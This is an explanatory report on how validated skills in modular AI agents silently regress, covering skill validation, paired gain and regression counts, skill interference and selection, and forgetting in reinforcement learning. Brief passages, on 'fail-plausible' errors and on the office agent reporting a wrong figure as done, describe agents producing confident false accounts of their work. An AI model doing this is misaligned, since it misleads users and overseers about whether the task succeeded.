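# Silent capability regressions in modular AI agents: how validated skills degrade and how the loss is detected and reversed

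## What counts as a silent capability regression in a modular agent?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, choosing an action at each step and using tools such as a search engine, a file reader or a database. Most current agents run on a large language model. A modular agent is made of components that different people can write, test and replace separately. This makes modular agents easy to extend, but it also creates a characteristic weakness. A component can pass its tests, be added to the agent, and work worse there some weeks later, often even though nobody has changed it. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning that something worked before a change and fails after it. A regression is silent if it raises no error and none of the tests or monitors in place at the time detects it.

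### The parts of an agent

A user might ask a small office agent to put last quarter's revenue for the northern region into the budget sheet. For such requests, the agent has one skill for finding the right document, one for extracting the figures and one for updating the spreadsheet.

The model at the centre of a modular agent only produces text, some of which is requests to use tools. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls, returns the results to the model and removes material when the text grows too long. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four elements that every harness needs: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's input; and control mechanisms, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. *The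 Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the word more broadly, counting prompts, skills and everything else except the model as part of the harness. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing faults because it separates the harness from the prompts and skills.

Besides the model, harness and skills, the office agent has a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), tools, a retrieval index for searching the company's documents, a memory of earlier sessions, and the serving software that runs the model. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

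*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, distinguishes six senses of "skill", including program code, written advice, packaged folders of instructions and small sets of learned parameters that attach to a model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a skill is a behaviour acquired by the agent's policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

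The office agent's skills are folders. In the format that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes, each folder holds a file of instructions and, optionally, further documents and scripts. At startup the agent loads the name and short description of every installed skill into the system prompt. The model reads a skill's full instructions only when it judges the skill relevant to the task, so a good skill doesn't help if the model picks another one. The descriptions also stay in the prompt during unrelated tasks, and Tank and Nama (2026) point out in *The Regression Tax* that a description can alter what the agent does even if the model never opens the skill.

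### What validation covers

Validation means the tests a component passes before its owner adds it to the agent. For a skill, these tests can be modest. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, a guide to the folder format, advises authors to start with two or three realistic prompts and run each one twice, with the skill and without it. Every run starts from a clean context, with no text from earlier work. The author then writes assertions, which are checkable statements about the output. For the extraction skill, an author might supply three quarterly reports and assert that the revenue figure matches the report and has the right currency.

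NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* describes a heavier procedure. It starts with automatic checks of format, licence and security, then looks for overlap with skills already in the catalogue, and ends with live runs in a sandbox, with and without the skill. The task set should include cases where the agent should not use the skill. Serious security findings or a failed live evaluation can block publication, while overlap with an existing skill produces only advice.

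Both procedures are useful for testing whether a skill helps an agent under particular conditions, but those conditions are easy to forget afterwards. A clean context prevents leftover text from muddling the comparison, but the extraction skill will rarely have one in actual use. By the time the model opens it, the context already holds a user's request, the results of a document search and the descriptions of the other skills. The author also tested the skill on the correct report, whereas in the agent the report comes from the document-finding skill, which sometimes picks the wrong one. The assertions cover only the faults that the author thought of.

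Testing the whole agent closes part of this gap. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels of ordinary software testing to agents: single components, interactions between components, and the complete system as a user experiences it. Tests of the complete system show whether the task succeeded but give little insight into why it failed. Component tests are better at locating a fault, but they cannot reveal one that arises only when components are combined. An agent whose skills have each passed validation may never have been tested at the other two levels.

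### Gains, regressions and the average

To find regressions, an engineer runs the same tasks before and after a change and compares the two results for each task. Each task has one of four outcomes. A task that failed before and passes now is a gain, and one that passed before and fails now is a regression. Tasks that pass both times are retained successes, and tasks that fail both times are persistent failures. Tank and Nama use this scheme to compare agents with and without skills, and it works equally well for a new model or a rewritten prompt.

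Suppose the office agent passes 80 of 100 test tasks. Its owners revise the extraction skill, and the agent now passes 82. The paired results could look like this:

| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 72 retained successes | 8 regressions | 80 |
| **Failed before** | 10 gains | 10 persistent failures | 20 |
| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The change in the pass rate equals gains minus regressions, divided by the number of tasks, which here is (10 − 8) / 100, or two percentage points. Two gains and no regressions would produce the same change, as would 20 gains and 18 regressions, so someone who sees only 80 and 82 cannot tell these cases apart. In the table, one in ten of the tasks that used to work now fails. If those eight tasks all involve reports in a foreign currency, the agent is much worse than it was last week for the staff who handle foreign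 accounts, while other people benefit from the gains.

A revised agent can also lose as many tasks as it gains. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes one such coding agent, which passed 27 of 89 tasks both before and after the revision.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence that an agent has regressed on a task, because a language model's output varies from run to run. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and nothing about it changes, it has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of passing the first run and failing the second. A hundred such tasks would produce about nine apparent regressions and nine apparent gains. A regression in the strict sense is a fall in the probability of success, and establishing one takes repeated runs and a statistical test.

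A grader can also record a regression when the agent has lost no ability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a benchmark that marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A grader that strict would penalize a new version of the office agent that merely rounded its figures. If a model learns to do a task without the skill that once helped it, the skill has become unnecessary, but this is not a regression because the task still succeeds.

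### What makes a regression silent

If the extraction skill started taking its number from the previous year's column after an update, the spreadsheet would still accept the validly formatted number, no program would crash, and the agent would finish by reporting that the budget sheet was up to date. If the skill crashed instead, the harness would log an error and someone would investigate.

Whether a regression is silent depends on the checks in place as much as on the fault. If the company flags any new entry that exactly matches the one from a year earlier, the wrong-column error triggers an alert on the first day. The usual defence before release is a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that engineers rerun after every change. Anthropic recommends that an agent pass nearly all of the tasks in such a suite, so that any drop points to something broken. The wrong-column error is an ordinary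 regression if the suite catches it, but a silent one if the suite misses it because every task happens to use reports with a single column.

Some writers use "silent" for a single event. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies it to a reply from an online service that has a success code and is properly formed but does not answer the request. For instance, a service might ignore a misspelled filter and return a count of all records instead of the matching ones, with no sign of the error in the reply. Such a failure is a regression only if the same request used to work. If the service has always ignored the filter, the failure may be just as harmful, but there is no earlier working version to restore.

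A conventional program tends to stop when it receives an error message instead of the document it expected, but a language model may keep writing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of incidents in a working agent system, coins the term "fail-plausible" for when the system turns an internal error into false output that is coherent and fits the context. In the office agent, the search tool could return an error message and the next step could still produce a revenue figure, so the user would not see the error.

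For this reason Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, also called a trace, from its outcome. The trace records the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the test checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For the office agent, the test opens the spreadsheet and compares the cell with the source.

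### Four routes to a regression

The most familiar cause is a change to the component itself. Someone edits the extraction skill to handle a new report layout, and the added instruction leads the model to misread the old layout. At least the edit has a date and an author, and it will prompt a careful team to rerun the skill's tests.

A capability can also regress when a neighbouring component changes. The company installs a fourth skill, for summarising financial reports, and its description fits many of the requests that used to lead to the extraction skill. The model now opens the new skill instead, although the extraction skill is unchanged and still passes its own tests. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) notes that software engineers have long studied components that work alone but fail together, whereas empirical studies of agent skills had mostly examined them one at a time.

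Tools and memory are also neighbours. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives the example of a calendar service that renames its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent then repeats a remembered call that was correct when stored but uses the old field name. The service accepts the call, ignores the old field and creates an event with no invitees.

The change may also be in the model or serving software beneath the skills. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the usual commercial case, in which a vendor retires a model on a published schedule and customers must move to its successor. Every request in their software then goes to a different model, although their own code is the same. One replacement can affect all three office skills at once, improving some and damaging others. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* also warns skill authors that a skill that worked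 well last month may behave differently today because the model and infrastructure around it have changed.

Finally, the inputs can change while the agent stays the same. For example, a supplier might start sending scanned pages instead of digital text, or the finance department might start stating revenue in thousands. Whether to call this a regression is partly a matter of taste, since the agent's results on an identical task haven't changed. This report includes it because, for the user, the same kind of request used to succeed and now fails.

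The extraction skill's original tests can expose only some of these routes. Rerunning them can reveal a bad edit, or a harmful model replacement if someone remembers to rerun them when the model changes. The tests will keep passing after a neighbouring skill has started handling the extraction skill's work, because they run in a clean context without that neighbour. They will also keep passing after the supplier switches to scans, because the test files are still the old digital ones. Routes can also combine. A new model may choose differently among the same four descriptions, so a conflict between two skills that previously had no effect can begin to affect results when the model is upgraded.

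### From a local loss to the whole agent

How much a faulty skill lowers the agent's overall success rate depends on how the agent uses it. In the budget request, all three skills must succeed in sequence. If each succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the agent fails about one request in seven. If the extraction skill's success rate then falls ten points to 85%, the task's success rate falls about nine points to 77% (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95), and the agent fails nearly one request in four.

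Multiplying the pass rates assumes that the skills fail independently, which is often false. A badly scanned report, for example, may cause both the search and the extraction to fail. With three skills at 95%, the agent would succeed on 95% of requests if all three failed on the same ones, and on 85% if no two failed on the same one. The multiplication also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier error and that each skill still passes 95% of the time on the inputs it gets from the previous skill. An engineer who knows only the separate pass rates can therefore put bounds on the agent's success rate but cannot calculate it.

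When few tasks use a skill, the overall score falls by much less than the success rate on those tasks. Suppose 10% of the office agent's tasks involve extracting figures, and success on those tasks drops from 95% to 75%. The overall score then falls by two points (0.10 × 20). In a suite of 100 tasks, that is two more failures, well within the variation that chance alone can produce. An improvement of about 2.2 points on the other 90% of tasks would cancel the drop. But an accountant who uses the agent only to extract figures would see failures rise from one request in twenty to one in four.

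## Why can skills that pass their tests separately fail together?

In some experiments, pairs of skills that never fail alone fail more than nine times out of ten when used together, so multiplying their separate pass rates doesn't reliably predict how a pair will perform. An agent's skills share the same model and input text, so adding one can change how the model uses the others. The model also has to pick the right skill from a list that grows with every addition.

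### Two skills in one model call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) provides the clearest demonstration, in a setting much simpler than an office agent. It describes small language models that were taught a set of skills, each as a soft prompt. A language model converts each piece of text into a row of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a block of such rows, here 20 per skill, that correspond to no actual words. Training adjusts only these rows, until the model produces the right output when given the block followed by an input. The rest of the model stays frozen, so learning one skill cannot overwrite another.

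Six of the skills transform strings of digits. The shift-left skill moves the first digit to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Applied to that result, the swap skill exchanges neighbouring digits to give 66747328. Another six skills edit short records, for instance by abbreviating a first name or adding 5 to a total. During training, no two new skills appeared together.

The team then tested ordered pairs of skills in two ways. With two calls, the model applied the first skill, and its output became the input to a separate call with the second. With one call, both skill blocks preceded the original input, and the model had to give the final result directly. The test supplied the correct skills in the correct order, so the model could not fail by choosing the wrong skills or order. The table gives average accuracy, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

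| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill never learned its task. Without that run the figure is 98.1%.

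An admission test that required 90% accuracy on eight-digit strings would have accepted 70 of the 72 digit skills trained across the four models. Yet on every model, all 27 ordered pairs of skills were significantly less accurate in one call than the skills' separate accuracies predict.

Using two calls helps because it gives the model more computation and a written intermediate result. But these models can also combine operations in one call, and whether they fail depends on which skills are combined. The digit models had already learned some basic operations, such as reversing a string, and each new skill was trained alongside most of them. When a new skill was combined with one of these familiar operations in one call, the median accuracy was 100% in either order.

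### Same job, different partner

The team tested several explanations without finding a common cause. Distance alone can disable a skill. When the researchers left 20 empty positions between a skill and its input, 63 of 66 skills that had worked alone had almost no effect. The team therefore retrained the digit skills with meaningless filler in half of the training inputs. On the smallest model, every skill then tolerated 20 rows of filler, but pairs of the retrained skills still reached a median of only 0.3% in one call.

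Training each skill beside other learned skills worked much better, raising median accuracy in one call to 98.0% and 95.3% on the two smaller Qwen models. The team then replaced the partner skills with separately trained ones that did the same jobs and each scored at least 90% alone. Median accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on the other. The retrained skills had apparently adapted to particular partners rather than to the jobs those partners did.

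This is the most worrying result in the study for someone who maintains a skill library, because a new version of a skill can pass every test the old version passed and still break the skills around it. The drops are far too large to be chance, but the researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results and ran it on only two models with one training method, so it needs repeating with others.

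Repairing a failed pair can also damage the retrained skill. Retraining one skill of each pair on eight examples of the combined task reduced its median accuracy on its original task to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and training run. Adding eight examples of the original task kept that accuracy between 88.9% and 99.0%, but doubled the amount of training data. With up to 1,024 examples of the combined task per pair, plus the same number for the original task, nearly all pairs on the three smaller models worked, and both skills still worked separately. But the repairs hardly carried over to new combinations. In a test on the smallest model, repaired skills reached 90.4% with the partners used in the repair and 10.4% with a partner left out of it.

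The office agent's skills are written instructions rather than soft prompts, and written skills interfered with each other less in some cases. The team wrote each record-editing skill as a document with a procedure and two worked examples. On the 7B model, 16 of the 18 pairs that edit different fields, such as a name and a total, came within ten points of their two-call accuracy, whereas all 18 had interfered as soft prompts. The documents still interfered on all six pairs where both skills change the total and the order matters, as when one adds 5 and the other doubles it. On the two smaller models, most of the document pairs that the team could test also interfered.

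The study used artificial tasks and models far smaller than those in commercial agents, and the team did not build an agent. Many real agents also write down intermediate results and use several calls, which makes them more like the two-call condition. The 7.6% figure therefore can't be used to predict how the office agent will perform. The study does show that skills that work separately may not work together, even when the agent picks the right skills and runs them in the right order.

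### Skills that break tasks the agent could already do

The main evidence about written skills in complete agents comes from a study by Tank and Nama, who compared agents with and without skill libraries on office work. The tasks were 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. The study tested three combinations of harness and model: OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each combination ran every task once without skills and once with each of three libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

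An analysis step extracted recurring causes of failure from the agents' own runs without skills, and three different skill-writing tools turned these into the skills in the libraries. The evaluation used the same benchmarks as those runs, so the gains may be larger than on fresh tasks.

Across all 18 comparisons (three libraries, three agents, two benchmarks), the libraries produced 553 gains and 324 regressions. These totals count each task separately for each library, so one task can appear several times. Every comparison included regressions, ranging from 2 to 41. On the Treasury questions, the library that helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 most had the fewest gains. It produced 10 gains and 2 regressions, while another library produced 12 gains and 7 regressions.

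Tank and Nama then read the traces of all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and classified them by cause.

| Cause of the regression | Count |
|---|---|
| A skill's procedure changed how the agent read its inputs | 59 |
| A skill's description changed behaviour although the agent never opened the skill | 14 |
| The agent both misread an input and skipped a check | 3 |
| Other or unclear | 5 |

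The most common cause is called grounding displacement. One example is a question about the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent running MiniMax-M2.7 found the figures 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With a skill library installed, it opened two skills about navigating documents and doing arithmetic. Following their procedure, it took the wrong figure for 1934, 949 instead of 549, and answered 542, though its subtraction was correct both times. In the office agent, a skill with general advice on finding figures could cause the same problem by sending the model to the wrong table in a report it used to read correctly.

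Tank and Nama call the second cause skill-description osmosis. On one question, about a moving average of the customs-duty rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.708% without skills. With each of the three libraries, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill in these runs. The only added text was the skills' descriptions, some of which mentioned "revised" figures or "customs". Tank and Nama conclude that this wording drew the model towards a revised version of the data.

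The same influence can also help. On the spreadsheet tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill in only 5% to 14% of runs, yet 84% to 93% of its gains came in runs where it opened none. If the descriptions caused any of those gains, removing a skill's influence requires taking its description out of the prompt as well as blocking the agent from opening it.

Verification displacement, where a procedure keeps the agent from making a check it would otherwise have made, has the weakest support. One question asks for the average growth in spending by the US judicial branch and the slope and intercept of a fitted line. The agent answered correctly without skills. With one library, it used a different growth figure and never reached a checked final answer, but the misread input may have been enough to cause the failure. A clearer example is a question about an absolute percentage change, which the agent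 with skills answered as −4.816 instead of 4.815. Rereading the question would have caught the minus sign, but Tank and Nama classify this case as a misread input. They attribute none of the 81 regressions to a missing check alone.

### How many of the regressions are chance?

Each agent ran each task only once under each condition, so the 324 regressions include some tasks that the agent would sometimes have failed anyway. The study didn't repeat the runs without skills, so it can't show how many, but the number could be large. Suppose an agent solves a quarter of the 392 spreadsheet tasks half of the time and is perfectly consistent on the others. Two identical runs would then differ by about 25 apparent regressions and 25 apparent gains (98 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 25). GPT-5.4-mini had 23 to 27 regressions and 28 to 30 gains per library, and it opened a skill on at most 1% of those tasks. Nobody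 has measured how consistent it is on them, but those results could be almost entirely noise.

Single runs also overstate losses on average, because every lucky success followed by an ordinary failure counts as a regression. They overstate gains in the same way when an unlucky failure is followed by an ordinary success.

The difference between gains and regressions is more reliable, since chance should produce about as many of one as of the other. After correcting for 18 comparisons, only three net effects are still statistically significant. All three are improvements, of 43, 43 and 47 tasks, and all come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the spreadsheet tasks. So the study provides good evidence that skill libraries can help, and no evidence that any of these libraries made an agent worse overall. Some regressions may still be real, since a library can harm some tasks while helping more of the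 others.

The traces are better evidence than the totals because they show what the agent did differently. But the customs-duty case is not decisive, because the three libraries that led to the same wrong answer were all compared with a single run without skills. If the agent gave the wrong answer three times out of four regardless of skills, one correct baseline run followed by three wrong ones would still occur about one time in ten (0.25 × 0.75³). With dozens of questions and three agents, we should expect a few patterns like that. One author also assigned all the labels, and nobody else checked them. Tank and Nama recommend a better test, in which the agent runs with no library, with descriptions only, and with the full skills.

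Some of the spreadsheet regressions are grading errors, because the grader could not calculate certain valid formulas and marked them wrong. In one task, the agent without skills used an ordinary lookup and passed, while the agent with skills used a newer function, produced the right values and failed. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to this fault, and the total of 324 still includes them.

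A separate study gives some support to the claim that a procedure can interfere with work the agent would otherwise do well. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely agents followed 79 real skills, with 70% of the score for carrying out the prescribed steps and 30% for avoiding forbidden actions. It compared each of 779 runs in which an agent had opened the relevant skill with a run of the same model on the same task without a skill library. Agents that scored above about 0.5 completed more of the task than they did without skills, and agents that scored below that level completed less.

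Han and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to a skill's tools or format and then fail to complete the procedure, so the result is neither what the skill asks for nor what the model would have produced by itself. This fits the grounding cases, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, so a run that was going badly for some other reason could have ended with both a low score and a poor result.

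### Choosing from a larger library

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested how the size of a skill library affects a model's choice of skill. The skills were artificial, with descriptions such as "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, received a task and a list of 5 to 200 skills. They only had to reply with the identifier of one skill, not carry out the task.

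Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and was about 20% with 200. The following curve fits the results closely:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ controls how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. GPT-4o, the larger model, did no better, with κ at 83.5. Xiaoxiao Li describes the pattern as a phase transition, a sudden drop past a critical size. The fitted curve falls more gradually, so a library's owner can't count on a safe limit below which adding skills doesn't reduce accuracy.

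Yubo Li's survey of skill libraries presents this experiment as the clearest controlled test of library size, but reports much higher accuracy than the experiment found: 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256. The original experiment stopped at 200 skills, where accuracy was near 20%.

Similar descriptions cause much of the loss in accuracy. In a second experiment, Xiaoxiao Li first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of 20 clearly different skills, and both models chose correctly every time. Li then added look-alikes with similar descriptions but different functions, such as an averaging skill beside the one for sums. Accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the list contained ten skills and one look-alike for each, even though it still had 20 entries. With two look-alikes for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. The office agent's summarising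 and extraction skills are open to the same confusion, even though its library is tiny.

Grouping the skills helps a model select the right one. When the model first chose a category and then a skill within it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on libraries of 60 or more skills rose from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. However, the groups in this test contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one of them counted as correct, so some of the recorded errors would have done no harm in practice.

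Han and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested newer models in a real harness, Claude Code. They installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 real skills, always including the one the task called for. Performance fell between 1 skill and 10, especially for the weaker models, and then barely changed up to 30. In most failures, the model opened no skill at all. The models seldom opened a wrong skill, and these mistakes mainly involved skills with broad, overlapping descriptions, such as one for test-driven development and one for software architecture.

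Part of the difference probably comes from the design of the tests. Xiaoxiao Li required the models to name a skill, while an agent in Claude Code can carry on without one. Skipping a skill is harder to notice than opening the wrong one, because the wrong choice is recorded in the agent's trace. An agent that ignores the extraction skill still produces a figure by its own method, and someone reading the trace would have to know to look for the missing entry.

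Neither study provides much evidence about libraries with hundreds or thousands of real skills. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes a test of selection with up to 50,000 skills. The test first measures how well each model chooses when the list contains only the skills it needs. Kimi K2.6 chose less accurately than the other models even then, so the size of the library could not explain all its later errors.

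The harness also affects how models use skills. In the main test by Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it on about 97% in both, but then carried out 63% of the prescribed steps in Claude Code and 49% in Codex. Moving an agent to another harness can therefore change both which skills the model opens and how well it follows them, even if the skills themselves stay the same.

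## How does deep reinforcement learning lose a skill it had already learned?

Deep reinforcement learning can destroy a skill itself, whereas the skills in the previous section were intact and failed because of what surrounded them. The policy is a neural network, and a skill is a behaviour produced by the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The skill has no separate file that an engineer could compare before and after training. Further training changes the same weights, so an old behaviour can disappear even while the training score rises.

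### How training overwrites a skill

A reinforcement learner generates its own training data, unlike a supervised learner, which trains on a dataset it is given. The policy acts, the environment returns rewards, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. If the policy stops reaching a situation, that situation drops out of the data, and no reward corrects the policy's behaviour there. That behaviour can still change, because training on other situations updates the same network weights.

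Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, give a toy example small enough to follow by hand. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple and then walk left to carry it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way home. It moves right with probability

σ(w · o + b)

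where w and b are the policy's only two weights and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The agent first learns only the walk home, and then has to learn the whole task.

If c is 0.1, a policy with w = −30 and b = 0 moves left 95% of the time on the way home and already moves right 95% of the time on the way out. A policy with w = 0 and b = −3 is just as good on the way home, but it also moves left on the way out, so it has to change before it can reach the apple. Because the observation is so small, training on the way out changes b ten times as fast as w. By the time b has risen to 3, the agent moves right 95% of the time in both phases, and its chance of a correct step home has fallen from 95% to 5%. No reward pushes b back down until the agent reaches the apple. Before this training, both policies would have scored the same on a test of the walk home.

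In the experiments, forgetting got worse as the apple was placed further away. It also got worse as c shrank, which made the policy rely more on b. The weights behind a skill are harder to identify in a large network.

### Near and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a task into near ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the near ones. They describe two situations in which a pre-trained policy forgets how to act in the far states. In the state coverage gap, the policy performs well in the far states but has never learned the near ones. In the imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and performs decently everywhere, but small errors near the start add up and keep it from getting far, so nearly all its new training data come from near states.

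NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, provides an example of the cloning gap. The starting policy had learned by imitating 115 billion moves of AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored 5,218 points on average, although it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced the score to 647, below the 776 scored by a network trained from scratch. To measure the loss deeper in the dungeon, the researchers saved 200 games when AutoAscend entered level 4 and had the policy continue from there. Its score on these games declined soon after fine-tuning began.

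In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, the policy had learned to play from Room 7 onward and then had to play from Room 1. The researchers regularly tested it in Room 7. Its success there dropped considerably during the first 20 million steps, before it had learned to reach the room by itself. Throughout that period, its game score was about the same as that of a run with protection against forgetting. The scores separated only when the agents began to enter Room 7. This is a silent regression in the strict sense, because the game score did not yet depend on the skill and so could not reflect its loss.

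The third test used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The policy could already do the last two stages every time, but it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up doing no better than a network trained from scratch. After 100,000 steps, it still gave a high probability to some of the right actions in the last stage, but its success rate there was zero, because forgetting only part of a task with many steps can be enough to make the policy fail completely.

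A control experiment supports this explanation. When the two familiar stages came first, the agent kept practising them and forgot nothing. In this setup, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the protected versions.

### Rehearsing old behaviour

The most direct remedy is to make the policy rehearse. Before fine-tuning, the engineers store a set B of states that the old policy handled well. During fine-tuning they minimize

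L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E_{s∼B} [ D_KL( π\*(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s) ) ]

Here θ stands for the current weights, and L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss on the new task. π\* is the old policy, which stays fixed, and π_θ is the current one. E_{s∼B} means an average over the stored states. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state have moved from the old policy's:

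D_KL = Σ_a π\*(a|s) · log( π\*(a|s) / π_θ(a|s) )

If the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the penalty is zero when the new policy keeps those probabilities, 0.37 when they become 50% and 50%, and 1.76 when they are swapped. The number λ sets how much the old behaviour matters relative to the new task.

With rehearsal, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time, which would mean about 95% success on each stage if the stages were equally hard and failed independently. The buffer held 10,000 samples, but 100 were enough for good results, although performance dropped further at the start.

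Two other methods change what the penalty compares. Kickstarting uses the same divergence, but on the states the current policy visits. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no stored states during fine-tuning. It penalizes changes to the weights themselves, by Σ F_i (θ\*_i − θ_i)², where F_i estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight i. The NetHack results were as follows:

| Policy | Average score |
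|---|---|
| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack but failed completely in the other two environments. In those two, the old policy had never learned the near states, so kickstarting's penalty held the agent to bad behaviour where it had to improve. Rehearsal worked in all three, but it protects only the behaviour in its buffer and preserves the old policy's faults.

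Someone must decide which behaviours to protect during fine-tuning. In NetHack, a side level with box-pushing puzzles gives no immediate reward. During ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost its ability to solve them as it learned to pursue quicker gains, even though solving them unlocks equipment that matters later. Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how to distinguish such a skill from a habit that the agent should lose.

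### Collapse late in training

Forgetting of this kind happens early, when a trained policy meets a new task, but a policy can also break down late in training on one unchanged task. The best-studied case involves proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm family used in the NetHack and Montezuma runs. PPO collects a batch of experience and makes several passes over it, comparing each recorded action's new probability with its probability when the batch was collected. Clipping should prevent sudden damage by stopping an action from contributing to the update once the ratio of these probabilities has moved beyond a limit, such as 20% up or down.

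In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues recorded what happened inside PPO networks on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They focused on the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features, which are the only input the final layer uses to choose an action.

The raw inputs to this layer's neurons grew first, in every game and task, and kept growing throughout training. Later the features became less varied. Feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features, declined in five of the six games. In the worst runs most neurons then died, giving the same output whatever the input, and rank fell to single digits. The score collapsed at about the same time, in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. By then the network had also lost much of its ability to learn anything new, so someone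 who watched only the reward curve would have noticed the problem too late for the network to recover through further training.

Clipping fails at this point because it checks each state separately, which works only if an update for one state hardly affects the others. When few neurons still respond, the features of different states are nearly multiples of one another, so an update for one state also changes the policy in the rest. Even when clipping blocks a state's own update, updates for other states can keep pushing that state's action probabilities past the limit.

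Entropy, a common health check, was misleading for the collapsed networks. It measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions, and a sharp fall usually means the policy has stopped exploring. The collapsed networks had high entropy because they chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state.

To test whether the features were involved in the collapse, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on how much each update changed the raw inputs to the neurons. The features stayed richer, the policy exceeded the clipping limits less, and the collapse no longer occurred in the two Atari games where they report this most clearly. This suggests that the decline in the features is a cause and not just a symptom, at least near the collapse. Their networks were small and had no normalization layers, which many modern networks use, and none was a Transformer, the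 design behind language models.

PPO can also lose the ability to learn in the opposite way, when its actions vary too little. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study policies that draw a robot's movements from a bell curve, and show that updates become larger and less stable as the curve narrows. They also note that researchers still do not agree on what causes the loss.

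### Language models that forget solved problems

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and tool use. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker marks the answers. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, reinforces or discourages each answer according to how its reward compares with the average for that problem. If all attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A problem that the model has mastered therefore stops contributing to training, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights. This resembles the split between near and far states in a video game, even though the set of problems stays the same.

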